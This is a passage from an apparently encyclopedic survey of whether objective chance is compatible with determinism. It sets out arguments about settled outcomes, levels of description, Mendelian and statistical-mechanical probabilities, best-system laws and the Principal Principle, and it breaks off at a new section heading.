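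Another possible reason is that people could in principle discover the exact past but not the future. Emery points out that no laboratory can measure every molecule in a glass of water. We can imagine a demon that could, but we can equally imagine one that could detect the future. Again the coin is a harder case, because Diaconis's machine can control a toss, whereas nobody has a device that detects how a toss will end except by measuring what comes before. So for coins, the exact past and the future do differ, but the difference is in what people can find out, and incompatibilists do not usually want chance to depend on that.

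*Deterministic Chance* (Eagle 2011) connects chance with the ordinary word "can". The chance that a thing will do something depends on whether it can do it, and Eagle argues that "it can happen" does not mean the same as "it is possible that it happens". For example, an ordinary coin can land tails but a two-headed coin cannot, and few people would withdraw either claim on learning that Newton's laws were true. Eagle argues that "can" and "chance" both vary in meaning with the context, and that this makes a reasonable initial case for chance in a deterministic world.

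This proposal is awkward for Lewis because, as a compatibilist about free will, he held that people are able to do things that the past and the laws together rule out. If a person can raise an arm even though determinism ensures that it will stay down, why can't a coin that is going to land heads also have a chance of landing tails? Lewis could reply that an ability is a general feature of a person or a coin, whereas a chance concerns one particular occasion. For example, a coin lying untouched in a drawer is still able to land tails, but it has no chance of doing so while it lies there.

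### Time and settled outcomes

Eagle (2019), in *Chance, Determinism, and Unsettledness*, later judged the argument over possibility a stalemate. In Eagle's account, compatibilists start with the probabilities in science, call them chances, and infer that the outcomes must be possible in some sense. Incompatibilists start with what the laws and the past allow, and infer that these probabilities are not chances. Both accept that chance requires possibility, so neither can use that claim to refute the other. Eagle looks for a better argument in how chance changes over time.

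Schaffer's link between chance and time is that only future outcomes have nontrivial chances, as Lewis also held. A chance of heads that stays at one half until the coin lands seems to fit this well, and Schaffer saw no problem here. (He argued separately against chances for the initial state of the universe.)

One difficulty for compatibilism is that it may give chances to past events. In a deterministic world, a coin tossed at noon lands heads if and only if the world at noon was in a heads-producing state, meaning an exact state from which the laws lead to heads. If the laws have no chance of being false, heads and the heads-producing state must have the same chance. So if heads still has a chance of one half while the coin is in the air, there is also a chance of one half that the world was in a heads-producing state at noon, even though noon has passed. Emery acknowledges that compatibilism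 may allow chances for past microscopic events, but replies that physics gives us little reason to think the past differs fundamentally from the future. A compatibilist who rejects chances for past events must allow that the laws have some chance of being false.

Eagle's incompatibilist argument leads to a similar choice. It uses the idea of an outcome's being settled, which is different from anyone's knowing it. Someone who arrives late at a meeting may not know that a vote has already settled the question under discussion. The argument has three steps:

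1. If an outcome has a nontrivial chance, it is not yet settled whether it will happen.
2. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws settle everything about the future.
3. So if a coin in a deterministic world had a one-half chance of landing heads, the result would be both settled and not settled, which is a contradiction.

Eagle finds step 1 hard to deny, because it sounds contradictory to say that the result is already settled as heads but the coin still has some chance of landing tails. Step 2 seems almost as secure. A compatibilist would also find it harder to answer by describing the toss more roughly, because a rough description may leave out the facts that settle the result but doesn't make the result unsettled.

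Step 2 depends on the laws being settled. On theories in which laws govern events, the laws would be the same however the future went, so they are settled from the start. But on Lewis's best-system theory, the laws summarise the whole course of history, including the future. Eagle imagines a deterministic world where about half of all coin tosses land heads, and where this is enough to give heads a chance of one half. Partway through that history, there is a tiny chance that every later toss will land heads. If that happened, the chance of heads would turn out to be more than one half. So by step 1, it is not yet settled which laws the world has, and although the past and the actual laws entail what will happen, they don't settle it.

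This reply shows that a compatibilist can consistently reject the argument, but not that chances exist in a deterministic world, since Eagle's example assumes that they do. The reply also conflicts with Lewis's claim that the laws never had any chance of being false, so his followers would have to give up that claim. Eagle notes that nearly all compatibilists already accept a theory of laws like Lewis's, so they are not adopting one merely to escape the argument. But he suggests that someone with no prior commitment might do best to accept the incompatibilist conclusion.

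Eagle considers another reply for compatibilists who reject such theories of laws. If "chance" and "settled" vary in meaning with context, a coin's result may count as unsettled in an everyday conversation where determinism is not in question. But presenting the argument brings determinism into question, so a compatibilist who gives this reply must accept the argument's conclusion whenever someone presents it.

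### Intrinsicness, laws and causation

The link with intrinsicness is that two intrinsically identical trials under the same laws have the same chances of each outcome. If every toss of a fair coin has a one-half chance of heads, duplicate tosses have equal chances, and Schaffer found no conflict here either. The link is a problem only for a compatibilist who gives different chances to a toss by hand and an identical toss by Diaconis's machine. That compatibilist must either count the hand or the machine as part of the trial or accept that the chance depends on more than the trial's intrinsic features.

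According to Schaffer's Lawful Magnitude Principle, if the chance of A at time t is x, then the laws of the world and its history up to t together entail that the chance is x. If the only laws are Newton's, they contain no probabilities and so cannot entail that a tossed coin has a one-half chance of landing heads. Schaffer concluded that the laws of a deterministic world do not support such a chance.

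But the principle does not determine which truths are laws. Suppose it is also a law that tossed coins have a one-half chance of landing heads. The history includes the toss, so history and laws together entail the chance, as the principle requires. Glynn argues that the laws of genetics are probabilistic laws of this kind, and that they could hold in a world whose basic physics is Newtonian. Newton's laws would still entail the result of each toss, so Glynn adds that the chances given by different laws must belong to different levels. Glynn also suggests strengthening the principle, so that whenever the laws entail a probability for an event, that probability is a chance. A function that gave only 0s and 1s would then fail to play the role of chance in any deterministic world with probabilistic laws.

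Causation may also favour the compatibilist. Schaffer's link between chance and causation is roughly that a chance that helps to explain how one event caused another must be a chance at some time between the two. A chance of heads while the coin is in the air meets this condition. Glynn argues that a function that assigns only 0s and 1s fits less well with causation. Many philosophers think that a cause typically raises the chance of its effect. But if the chance of heads was 1 long before anyone touched the coin, the flick of the thumb did not raise it. An incompatibilist can answer that the flick did raise the chance compared with what it would have been otherwise, because if nobody had flicked the coin, the chance of its being tossed and landing heads would have been 0.

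Most of Schaffer's links, in their ordinary forms, are platitudes that a compatibilist can accept. For example, an outcome that has a chance of happening must be possible, and chances must have some basis in the laws. These links exclude determinism only if we add that possibility depends on the exact history and the fundamental laws, or that only the fundamental laws can be a source of chances. Compatibilists deny these additions, so an incompatibilist cannot treat them as part of what everyone means by "chance". The claim that a determined outcome is already settled is more persuasive, because people find it obvious before they have any theory of chance.

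### Can epistemic chance do the same work?

Schaffer thought that scientists could keep using probabilities even if the world is deterministic. He called these probabilities "epistemic chance", meaning, in a phrase quoted by Eagle, "objectively informed chance with scientific credentials". An epistemic chance suits someone with incomplete information, but its value depends on good scientific theory, not on personal opinion. A physicist who knows only the temperature of a glass of water can give the ice in it a very high epistemic chance of melting, and anyone with the same information and the same theory should agree. Epistemic chances are similar to Lewis's counterfeit chances, but Schaffer emphasises their value to science, whereas Lewis had gamblers in mind.

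Epistemic chance, the degree of belief a reasonable person ought to have, seems to be enough for making predictions. Emery, a compatibilist, accepts this, so she rests the case for compatibilism on explanation. The argument about time and possibility shows at most that a deterministic world could contain chances. Emery calls this position weak compatibilism in *Compatibilism about Chance and Determinism*. Robust compatibilism is the view that such chances exist in the actual world or in worlds fairly close to it, such as those where our best deterministic theories are true. To support it, a compatibilist needs to find a scientific purpose that only chances can serve.

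In *Chance, Possibility, and Explanation*, Emery begins with a case in which nearly everyone accepts that there are chances. Sally, now a physicist, sends silver atoms through a set of magnets under indeterministic laws, and most of the atoms swerve upwards. Nothing about the atoms distinguishes those that go up from those that go down. Emery argues that the high chance of going up must explain the pattern, because nothing else could, and without an explanation we would have no reason to expect the pattern to continue. She proposes that a probability is a chance if its being high explains why events of that kind are frequent. Suppose instead that someone secretly turns the magnets round, but most atoms happen to go up anyway. Sally doesn't know about the change, so she is still confident that each atom will go up. Her confidence does not explain what the atoms do, so it is not a chance.

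Emery then applies the same test to deterministic physics. Newton's laws allow a broken mug to reassemble itself and jump back onto the table, since they permit any process to run in reverse. The standard explanation of why we never see this is that it is extremely improbable. People's ignorance does not explain why mugs stay broken, just as it does not explain why Loewer's ice melts. So if the improbability explains this, the improbability must be an objective feature of the world.

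Schaffer instead explains what happens by the exact initial state and the laws. This works for a single glass of water, where the exact positions and motions of the molecules led to the ice melting, but less well for the frequency of melting. If we explain every observed glass this way, we learn that each started in a state that leads to melting. That gives us no reason to expect the next glass to start in such a state, yet we confidently expect its ice to melt. Emery claims only that the probabilistic explanation is genuine, not that it is the best one in every context. But the argument is weaker here than with the silver atoms, where there was no alternative, because the frequencies may depend on some other objective fact, such as the share of possible initial states that lead to melting. An incompatibilist could accept that fact without calling it a chance.

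Exact initial states are even less help with events that never took place. Suppose someone says that if a cup had been dropped just now, coffee would have spilled on the floor. Emery suggests that this claim is true because a spill would have been very likely. Nobody dropped the cup, so there is no actual exact state from which to work out the result. Scientists rely on claims of this kind when they ask how one quantity depends on another, and Emery argues that the probabilities that make them true must therefore be objective. An incompatibilist could say instead that the claim is true because coffee spills in all the most similar worlds where someone drops the cup. But then a single such world without a spill would make the claim false, and most everyday claims of this sort could be false for the same reason.

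The argument from explanation also creates a problem for compatibilists. Most of them think the actual pattern of events determines the chances, as the best-system theory holds. Emery doubts that such chances can explain the pattern that determines them, and suggests that compatibilists may need chances that are independent of it. But Eagle's main reply to the argument about settled outcomes requires laws that depend on the pattern. A compatibilist who makes both chances and laws independent of the pattern, so that they can explain it, cannot give that reply.

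## Can an event be determined at one level of description and chancy at another?

Suppose a world lasts for only two moments. At the first moment it is in one of two exact states, a1 or a2. Its laws always take a1 to b and a2 to c, so the world is deterministic. A rougher description puts a1 and a2 in the same macrostate, A, while b falls in macrostate B and c in macrostate C. At this level of description, either B or C can follow A, and A does not determine which.

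Several compatibilists use this idea to answer Lewis. They hold that chance is relative to a level of description. A coin's exact speed and spin are like a1 or a2, and the everyday description, that someone is tossing a coin, is like A. Heads may have a chance of 1 relative to the exact speed and spin but one half relative to the everyday description, just as B is certain given a1 but not given A.

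### States, histories and levels

In *Emergent Chance*, List and Pivato (2015) turn this idea into a general framework. They begin with the set of states a system can be in. A history assigns the system a state at each time, and the laws allow only some histories. A history is deterministic if, at every time, the laws allow only one continuation of its course so far.

They then add a mapping that takes each exact state to a higher-level state. Many exact states can map to the same higher-level state, but a system can't change at the higher level without changing at the lower one. Applying the mapping at every moment turns an exact history into a higher-level history. In the toy world, a1 followed by b becomes A followed by B, and a2 followed by c becomes A followed by C. The exact histories differ from the start, but the higher-level histories both begin with A and then branch. So a system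 can be deterministic at one level and indeterministic at another.

List and Pivato show that a finer description than the toy one need not remove the branching. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 changes at each step by a fixed rule. If it is one half or less, it doubles. If it is more than one half, the next number is 2 minus its double. Starting from 1/7, the numbers are 1/7, 2/7, 4/7, 6/7, 2/7 and so on. If we record only whether each number is in the left or right half of the range, the record begins left, left, right, right, left. For any finite sequence of lefts and rights, there is a starting number that produces it, so whatever the record has been so far, it can continue either way. The branching remains if we record quarters or eighths instead of halves, because the rule keeps doubling small differences until they show up in the record.

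List and Pivato accept most of Schaffer's links between chance and other ideas, and agree that they rule out nontrivial chances in a deterministic history. But they apply the links separately at each level. At the everyday level, a complete history of the world up to a toss is admissible evidence, and it leaves both heads and tails possible. Unlike Glynn, they don't need to call the exact state of the coin inadmissible, because it isn't among the events that have probabilities at that level. They call it a category mistake to ask for the everyday chance of heads given the exact state.

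Lewis would say that these higher-level chances only measure our ignorance of the exact state. List and Pivato reply that a probability is purely epistemic if it would become 0 or 1 for someone who knew the whole history so far at the relevant level. Before a gambler throws two dice, the history at the everyday level doesn't settle how they will land, so the chance of a pair of ones can be 1/36. Once the dice have landed behind a screen, that history includes the result. An onlooker may still have a credence of 1/36 in a pair of ones, but only because they haven't seen the dice.

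They add that a critic who calls both of these probabilities epistemic can no longer tell them apart. This seems too strong. Lewis could distinguish them by what people can feasibly find out, as he did with counterfeit chance. Anyone can look behind a screen, but hardly anyone can measure a throw exactly. The test identifies a real difference between the two cases, but both sides can explain it.

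List and Pivato also question whether the lowest level should settle the matter. They prove that any indeterministic system could be the coarse version of a deterministic one. For example, the deterministic system could be a book containing the whole history of a world, together with a clock that shows which page has been reached. The book never changes and the clock moves predictably, but someone who sees only the pages reached so far can't tell what comes next. Similarly, any deterministic system could be the coarse version of an indeterministic one. There might be an endless series of levels that alternate between the two, and then it would make no sense to ask whether the world was deterministic without naming a level. These are mathematical possibilities, not proposals about physics. An incompatibilist can accept them and still hold that in a world with a lowest level, that level determines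 the chances.

### Laws of genetics in a deterministic world

Glynn starts from the sciences rather than an abstract framework. Suppose two pea plants each carry one gene for round peas and one for wrinkled, and one gene for yellow peas and one for green. Round and yellow are dominant, meaning that a plant needs only one copy of the gene to show the trait. By Mendel's laws, their offspring Tom has a 3/4 probability of having round peas and a 1/4 probability of having green ones. The traits are inherited independently, so the probability of round, green peas is 3/4 × 1/4, or 0.1875. But if the world is Newtonian, its exact history and Newton's laws already determine what Tom's peas will be like, so the chance that they will be round and green is either 1 or 0.

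Glynn counts Mendel's laws as genuine laws even in this world because they support claims about what would happen if someone crossed two plants, help to explain results, and gain support from experiments. Mendel's experiments involved 29,000 plants and gave ratios of about 9:3:3:1 when he followed two traits at once. Round, green peas account for one of the 3s. Glynn concludes that if the laws are objective, so are the probabilities they contain.

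The two chances contradict each other only if an outcome has a single chance at a given time. Glynn compares levels with times. Nobody sees a contradiction in an outcome's having one chance on Monday and another on Tuesday, and in the same way 0.1875 can be Tom's chance at the level of genetics while 1 or 0 is the chance at the level of physics. Glynn restates three of Schaffer's links accordingly:

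- **Lawhood:** the chance of an outcome at a level follows from the history of the world and the laws of that level.
- **Credence:** someone whose evidence consists of the history and the laws of a level should have a credence equal to the chance at that level.
- **Possibility:** if an outcome has some chance at a level, it happens in at least one possible world with the same history so far and the same laws of that level.

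Newton's laws play no part in chances at the level of genetics, so a chance of 0.1875 satisfies all three conditions. A chance of 1 or 0 at that level would violate the link between chance and credence, because someone who knew Mendel's laws but not Newton's should have a credence of 0.1875 that Tom will have round, green peas.

Leaving the history unrestricted creates a problem. Suppose someone knew the exact state of every earlier cross and saw that states like the present one had always led to round, green peas. They could learn from the history much of what they could have learned from Newton's laws. Glynn recognises this problem for theories on which the laws summarise history, and suggests restricting the history to the same level as the laws. This brings the proposal closer to List and Pivato's.

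Glynn also offers a reason to prefer the restated link with possibility. Suppose physics is almost deterministic, and only a freak quantum event could stop Tom from having round, green peas. Mendel's laws give the other combinations a total chance of 0.8125. Schaffer's principle permits this chance, since the freak event makes those combinations possible. But if we removed that tiny uncertainty from physics, the chance would have to fall from 0.8125 to 0, which Glynn finds hard to believe. Lewis could reply that if each outcome has only one chance at a time, the chance of the other combinations was already close to 0, not 0.8125. The example is persuasive only if we already think Mendel's probabilities are chances in an indeterministic world.

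### Grouping states does not provide numbers

In the toy world, grouping a1 with a2 shows that either B or C can follow A. It doesn't show that B has a chance of one half, or any other chance. Sober, in *Evolutionary Theory and the Reality of Macro Probabilities* (2010), gives an equation that makes clear what is missing. Applied to the toy world, with the slash again meaning "given", it is

P(B/A) = P(B/a1) × P(a1/A) + P(B/a2) × P(a2/A)

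The laws make P(B/a1) equal to 1 and P(B/a2) equal to 0, so the probability of B given A is P(a1/A), the probability that a world in macrostate A is in exact state a1. Deterministic laws don't supply this number. Similarly, the probability that a tossed coin lands heads is the probability that the toss has one of the combinations of speed and spin that lead to heads.

List and Pivato's example has the same gap. Every record of a given length corresponds to a stretch of starting numbers, and all these stretches are equally long. The natural choice, a chance of one half each for left and right at every step, assumes that equally long stretches are equally probable. A chance of two thirds for left at every step would allow the same records. List and Pivato acknowledge that many sets of chances would fit, and say that they need only one that meets their requirements. They have shown that determinism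 is compatible with higher-level chances, but whether a deterministic world contains any, and how large they are, depends on something besides the grouping. Glynn makes a similar point about biology, and proposes adding to the laws a rule that gives probabilities to the exact states.

Sober argues that these probabilities can be as objective as mass. If different people weigh an object by different methods and get almost the same answer, the best explanation is that the object has a mass that doesn't depend on what they think. Similarly, if many people each toss a coin at least a thousand times and all get close to 51% heads, the best explanation is that something causes about 51% of the tosses to start with a speed and spin that lead to heads. Such agreement is good evidence of an objective cause, but an incompatibilist could accept the cause and deny that it is a chance, for instance by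 describing it as a pattern in how people's hands move.

Sober also tries to explain where the probabilities of the exact states come from by deriving them from the probabilities of still earlier exact states. In a deterministic world, this only moves the question back. Each earlier state leads with certainty either to a1 or to something else, so a1 can have a probability between 0 and 1 only if the earlier states do too. The probabilities might ultimately come from a law about the beginning of the universe, or the resulting probabilities might depend very little on which ones we start from.

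### Which level should guide belief?

Someone who knows that the toy world is in state a1 should be certain that B will follow, whatever the chance of B given A. Sober derives this from the principle of total evidence, under which people should use all the information they have. Anyone who knows that the world is in a1 also knows that it is in A, so the more detailed probability is based on all the information behind the rougher one. The principle supports the priority that Handfield and Wilson give to more detailed chances.

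Sober thinks that more detailed information nearly always makes a difference to a probability. The probability that someone who has smoked 10,000 cigarettes will get lung cancer is an average over people who inhaled different amounts of the harmful ingredients. A smoker who knew how much they had inhaled should use the probability for that amount. But Sober denies that this makes the average subjective. He imagines a being that knows the entire future directly and so needs no laws to make predictions. The laws of quantum mechanics would still be objectively true. So even if Laplace's demon has no use for a coin's probability, that doesn't show that the probability is unreal.

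This is a good reply to the argument from the demon. But the exact state of a coin in the air is still a better guide to the result than the everyday chance of heads. The everyday chance can therefore be objective, as Sober says, without being what Lewis meant by "chance".

A harder problem arises when two theories imply different degrees of confidence for a person with the same evidence. Meacham, in *Autonomous Chances and the Conflicts Problem*, describes a world made of a 100-by-100 grid of grey objects. At a certain moment, every object turns either white or black. About half of them turn white, but only 40 of the 100 in the top row do. A theory of single objects gives each object a 50% chance of turning white, while a theory of columns gives each column a 40% chance of having a white object at the top. Suppose someone knows everything about this world except the colour of the top object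 in the last column. If both theories are true, that person should be both 50% and 40% confident that it is white. The rule that more detail takes priority doesn't resolve the conflict, because the person applies both theories to the same evidence.

List and Pivato's ban on mixing levels doesn't solve this problem either. A person may describe the event as an object turning white or as a column getting a white top, but they need a single degree of confidence that it will happen. A compatibilist could say which theory to follow, but if chances are supposed to guide belief, it is then unclear why the other theory's number should count as a chance.

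Meacham argues against theories, such as Hoefer's, that let each science have chances independent of physics. Glynn's theory may have the same problem, depending on its details. Handfield and Wilson avoid the conflict because all their chances come from the same rational starting credences, so two chances of the same event can differ only if the evidence differs. Sober's averages are also consistent if they all come from one probability distribution over exact states. But compatibilists who avoid the conflict this way have to give up some of the independence of the higher-level sciences, because genetics, for example, could not then have chances that disagreed with the distribution.

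### Is the choice of levels objective?

Grouping the toy world's states differently makes the open possibilities disappear. If we group a1 with b and a2 with c, a world that begins in one group always stays in it. So the same world is indeterministic under one grouping and deterministic under another. Lewis objected to counterfeit chance because its value depends on how we divide up the possibilities, and that objection seems to apply here too.

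List and Pivato reply that they never claimed the levels themselves are objective. They hold that once we have chosen a level, it is a matter of fact whether its histories branch and which probabilities meet the requirements for chance, even if we chose the level only because we couldn't measure anything finer. Sober makes a related comparison with distance. It makes no sense to ask for the true distance to Madison without saying where we are measuring from, but the distances from Boston and from Baltimore are both objective.

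Higher levels are also useful for reasons unrelated to missing information. List and Pivato give the example of a few drops of dye spreading through a tank of still water. Each dye particle follows a path that is extremely hard to model, but the density of the dye changes in a regular way that a single equation describes. A list of all the particles' positions would not make this regularity obvious. Some groupings are therefore much more useful than others for describing what happens.

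But if any grouping or vocabulary can define chances, they become too easy to produce. Meacham imagines 90 particles, ten with each whole number of grams from 1 to 9. At one moment some of them vanish, and the heavier ones tend to survive. The simplest good summary is that a particle's chance of surviving is its mass in grams divided by 10, so an 8-gram particle has a chance of 0.8. Meacham then invents a quantity called "schmass", which is mass with 2 and 8 swapped and 4 and 6 swapped. Survival shows no steady trend with schmass, and the simplest good summary may be that every particle has a chance of 0.5. Both vocabularies describe the particles in equal detail, so neither is at a higher level, yet they give the same particle different chances.

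Glynn's version of the view can exclude schmass. For Glynn, one science is at a higher level than another if arrangements of the lower science's properties make up the higher one's, as arrangements of molecules make up genes. The laws at each level must also use reasonably natural properties, and schmass is not one. Glynn admits that naturalness comes in degrees, and that this may make the laws partly subjective. That is a serious concession by Emery's strict standard, on which a chance can't depend on what kind of creatures people are. But Lewis could not easily object to it, because he accepted that the standards of simplicity and informativeness in his own theory of laws are not fully objective either.

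## Can the laws of a deterministic world include probabilities?

Lewis's theory of laws may give compatibilists a source for the numerical values of the probabilities, which grouping states cannot provide. Several philosophers argue that, by the theory's standards, the laws of a deterministic world can include probabilities, though Lewis thought they could not.

### The best system

Each candidate for Lewis's best system consists of some axioms and everything that follows from them. The best system is the one that best balances simplicity against strength, Lewis's word for informativeness. The two can conflict, since a complete list of events is highly informative but far too long to be simple, and a system with one short axiom may leave almost everything out. Philosophers call this kind of theory Humean, after David Hume, because it treats laws as summarising the pattern of events rather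 than producing it.

For systems that include chances, Lewis's third standard is fit, the probability that a system gives to the actual course of events. *David Lewis's Humean Theory of Objective Chance* (Loewer 2004) treats fit as a kind of informativeness, since someone who trusts a system with good fit will be confident of many things that happen.

Imagine a world with exact deterministic laws and 10,000 coin tosses, 5,003 of which land heads. The laws of motion do not entail any of these results by themselves, because they only connect one state of the world with another. If we added the starting speed and spin of every coin, the system would entail every result, but it would need 10,000 extra entries. We could instead add one rule, that each toss independently has a probability of one half of starting with a speed and spin that lead to heads. This rule doesn't entail the result of any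 single toss, but it takes only one line, and someone who trusts it will be about 95% confident that between 4,900 and 5,100 of the tosses land heads.

Fit keeps the number in the rule close to the frequency. A rule with one half makes the actual sequence of results more than 10^88 times as probable as a rule with 0.6 would. A rule with 0.5003 fits better still, but it makes the sequence only about 0.2% more probable and is less simple, so the best system would probably contain one half. Chances can therefore differ from frequencies on this theory. Because the rule covers all coins, a coin that someone tosses only once also has a chance of one half.

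In *Determinism and Chance*, Loewer argues that Lewis was wrong to assume that the best-system theory requires chances to come from laws about how one state leads to the next. If a probability distribution over starting conditions adds a lot of information and little complexity, it belongs to the best system and is therefore a law. It can't conflict with deterministic laws of motion, because it concerns only how things start.

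Hoefer (2007), in *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, suggests another reason Lewis may have had for excluding probabilities. Perhaps he thought deterministic laws were already as informative as laws could be, so adding probabilities would only make the system longer. But the laws in the coin example entail almost nothing about what actually happens until we add the state of the world at some time. Lewis never explained whether a description of that state would count as one axiom or infinitely many. The compatibilist needs the description to make a system much less simple. If the exact state of a whole world counted as one simple axiom, a system could include it and entail every event, so there would be no need for probabilities.

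The coin rule is compatible with Lewis's 1994 restriction, which excludes any system on which an outcome will happen but has some chance of not happening. Combined with the laws of motion, the rule gives zero probability to a toss that starts in a heads-producing state and lands tails. The chance of heads becomes 1 only if we also require chances to be based on the exact starting state. Briggs likewise holds that chances in a deterministic world can belong to the laws and guide credence.

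### Gases, ice and the early universe

The most important real case is statistical mechanics, which physicists use to explain heat and the behaviour of gases by the motions of molecules. Suppose someone removes a partition that holds a gas in the left half of a box. The gas soon fills the box, but Newton's laws do not guarantee this. If every molecule of the spread-out gas exactly reversed its direction, the gas would retrace its path into the left half. So some microstates of a gas that fills a box lead it to gather on one side. Similarly, some microstates of a gas in the left half lead it to shrink into a corner.

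Such microstates are extremely rare. With only 100 molecules, about one in 10^30 of the ways to arrange them in the box puts them all on the left, and a real box may hold more than 10^20 molecules. Physicists compare sets of microstates by their volume in phase space, an abstract space with six dimensions for each particle, three for its position and three for its momentum. Each point in it represents a microstate of the whole system. By this measure, nearly all the microstates in which the gas is in the left half lead to its filling the box once the partition is gone. To predict that it will do so, we have to treat shares of volume as probabilities, and Newton's laws alone do not justify that.

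Treating every microstate compatible with the present as equally probable leads to absurd conclusions about the past. Nearly all the microstates compatible with a half-melted ice cube in water lead to more melting over the next ten minutes. But Newton's laws work equally well in both directions of time, so nearly all these microstates also come from earlier states with less ice. On that assumption, the ice almost certainly formed by itself from lukewarm water.

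The philosopher David Albert avoided this conclusion by applying the distribution to the beginning of the universe. His version of statistical mechanics, which Loewer adopted, uses the idea of entropy. Roughly, the entropy of a macrostate is higher the greater the volume of microstates compatible with it, so a gas has lower entropy in half a box than when it fills the box. The theory has three parts:

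- **Dynamics:** deterministic laws of motion, such as Newton's.
- **Starting macrostate:** the universe began in a particular macrostate of very low entropy.
- **Distribution:** the probabilities are uniform over the microstates compatible with that starting macrostate.

Albert and Loewer later nicknamed this package the Mentaculus, after a "probability map of the universe" in a film by the Coen brothers. It gives a probability to an event A given any later macrostate M:

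P(A/M) = V(M and A) / V(M)

V(M) is the volume of the permitted starting microstates that lead to M, and V(M and A) is the volume of those that lead to both M and A. If M describes a world in which someone is about to toss a coin, and half of V(M) leads to heads, the probability of heads given M is one half. If M describes a glass of warm water with ice in it, the probability that the ice will soon melt is very close to 1.

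If M is replaced with the exact microstate of the world just before the toss, only one history passes through it, so heads has a probability of 1 or 0. The formula no longer applies, because a single point has no volume, but the laws of motion determine the probability. This probability and the earlier one come from the same distribution and differ only because they take different facts as given. The package therefore avoids the conflict that Meacham found between independent theories.

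The distribution also fits well with how people learn. Someone who starts with the package's probabilities as their credences and then reads a thermometer will rule out the microstates that don't match the reading. As Loewer points out in *Determinism and Chance*, their credences remain uniform over the rest. This gives a reason for spreading probability uniformly over the microstates that match a measurement, a practice physicists often justify by ignorance alone.

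Loewer argues that the distribution is a law mainly on the grounds that other laws depend on it. It seems to be a law that ice melts in warm water, and that people grow older. Experience confirms both generalisations, and both support claims about what would happen in untried cases. Newton's laws entail neither, since they allow both processes to run backwards. In the package, both generalisations follow with a probability close to 1. If the distribution were only somebody's degrees of belief, that person's beliefs would be part of what makes it a law that ice melts, which Loewer finds incredible.

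Popper concluded that the success of statistical mechanics shows that the basic laws are indeterministic. Loewer replies that some starting conditions, together with deterministic laws, would produce everything we have observed about heat. They would make it true that ice melts, but this truth would not be a law. An incompatibilist can accept that and say that "ice melts" is a very reliable consequence of how the universe happened to begin. That makes it harder to explain why we should expect the next ice cube to melt, because the reason can't be a law.

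### Should these probabilities guide belief?

By Lewis's test, a probability in the best system counts as a chance only if people who know it should match their credences to it. Loewer argues that the best-system theory ensures this. People get information from a statement of probability only if they let it affect their credences. So when we count good fit in favour of a system, we already assume that people will use its probabilities in that way.

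Loewer illustrates the point with a reversed rule, under which a person's credence in an outcome is 1 minus its probability. Someone who used this rule would judge systems differently, so if our best system gives rain a probability of 0.7, theirs would give it 0.3, and they would end up 70% confident of rain, as we are. The Principal Principle is just the easiest of many equivalent rules. This shows that people who ignore the chances are irrational in one sense, because they accept a system as the best source of advice about what to believe and then don't follow that advice. Loewer admits that it doesn't prove they will lose their bets.

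Hoefer offers a more practical argument, based on a version of the theory that doesn't require chances to come from the laws. On Lewis's view, people would have to wait for physicists to settle whether the world is deterministic before they knew whether lotteries involve chance, and Hoefer thinks this can't be what anyone means by "chance". For Hoefer, chances are patterns in the results of well-defined set-ups, such as fair coin tosses. They are like the greyness of a photograph made of black and white grains. If 40% of the grains are white and they are evenly scattered, any fairly large patch will be about 40% white, and the greyness is an objective feature of the photograph even though no single grain is grey.

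Not every frequency forms such a pattern. Hoefer's example is a 09:37 train to work. If its arrival times vary irregularly from day to day but their overall spread stays the same for years, there is an objective chance that it will be on time. If instead it is nearly always late on Fridays and punctual on Mondays, and its record otherwise changes unpredictably over the years, we could still calculate how often it was on time, but Hoefer doubts that this frequency would be an objective chance.

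The argument for following such chances starts with a set-up that occurs very many times and gives an outcome a chance of x. By Hoefer's definition, the outcome's frequency is close to x and stays fairly stable, so in most runs of moderate length, the outcome's share of cases will also be close to x. Someone who has to guess that share repeatedly will usually make smaller errors by guessing x than by guessing any clearly different fixed number. Knowing the outcomes in advance would allow better guesses, but nobody has that knowledge.

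Hoefer extends this to single events. Guessing x for a whole run means having a credence of x in each case, and the strategy could hardly be reasonable if the individual credences were not. This seems right as long as the person can't tell the cases apart.

The argument is weaker for rare set-ups. Hoefer's theory gives each slot on a 43-slot roulette wheel a chance of 1/43, because of the wheel's symmetry and the behaviour of other wheels. But people might spin such a wheel only 800 times in all of history, and the ball might land on double zero 32 times, or 1 in 25. Hoefer accepts that gamblers who guess 1/43 may then do worse than gamblers who guess 1/25.

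### Chances that could undermine themselves

On both versions of the theory, the pattern of events determines the chances. This leads to a problem called undermining, which made Lewis revise the Principal Principle. Loewer gives the example of a world of 1,000 coin flips, about half of which land heads, so its best system gives heads a chance of one half on each flip. After 500 flips, half of which landed heads, the chance that all the remaining flips will land heads is 1 in 2^500. But if they did, three quarters of all the flips would be heads, and the best system would give heads a different chance.

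Someone who is certain of the actual best system and knows that the world contains only these flips can rule that future out, but the original principle sets their credence in it at 1 in 2^500. Lewis's 1994 revision of the principle sets it at zero.

Hoefer keeps the original principle but restricts its use. The argument for following chances applies to small and medium-sized sets of events, so nobody should apply it to a set large enough to change the chances. Loewer can't restrict the package's probabilities so easily, because they cover entire histories of the universe. But the difficulty has little effect in practice, since what happens in one glass of water makes almost no difference to which system is best.

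### Can a theory do without a distribution?

Ismael (2009) argues in *Probability in Deterministic Physics* that a deterministic physics without probabilities would be almost useless. Even a physicist who measured everything in a laboratory exactly would not know the exact state of the world outside it. The physicist's knowledge is compatible with a region of phase space, and different points in that region lead to very different futures. In one, a fast-moving comet destroys the apparatus, and in another, all the air in the room gathers in one corner. Deterministic laws allow these futures as well as the expected one. The physicist ignores them because they are improbable, but the laws of motion do not imply that they are.

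Ismael argues that evidence depends on probabilities too. Suppose that two quantities always rise and fall together, although a theory treats them as unconnected. This counts against the theory because the theory makes such a coincidence very improbable, even though it allows starting conditions that would produce one. The theory can make the coincidence improbable only if it includes a probability distribution over starting conditions.

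A critic may reply that physicists can supply these probabilities from their own credences. Ismael answers that whether an experiment supported a theory would then depend on the person. She adds that we can't describe ignorance without some standard for which possibilities are equally probable. For example, a dinner guest who thinks "sea bass on quinoa pilaf" is as likely as all other menus combined has a surprisingly definite opinion about dinner, rather than being ignorant about it.

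This is a strong argument that physical theories need a distribution that isn't merely personal. But it doesn't show that the probabilities are chances in Lewis's sense, since Schaffer's epistemic chances could serve for both prediction and evidence. Lyon (2011), in *Deterministic probability*, argues that the probabilities in statistical mechanics and evolutionary theory are neither chances nor credences but a third kind, "counterfactual probability", because their main role in explanations is to give information about what would have happened in other circumstances. Lyon therefore agrees with Loewer that the probabilities are objective, and with Lewis that they are not chances.

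### Why a uniform distribution?

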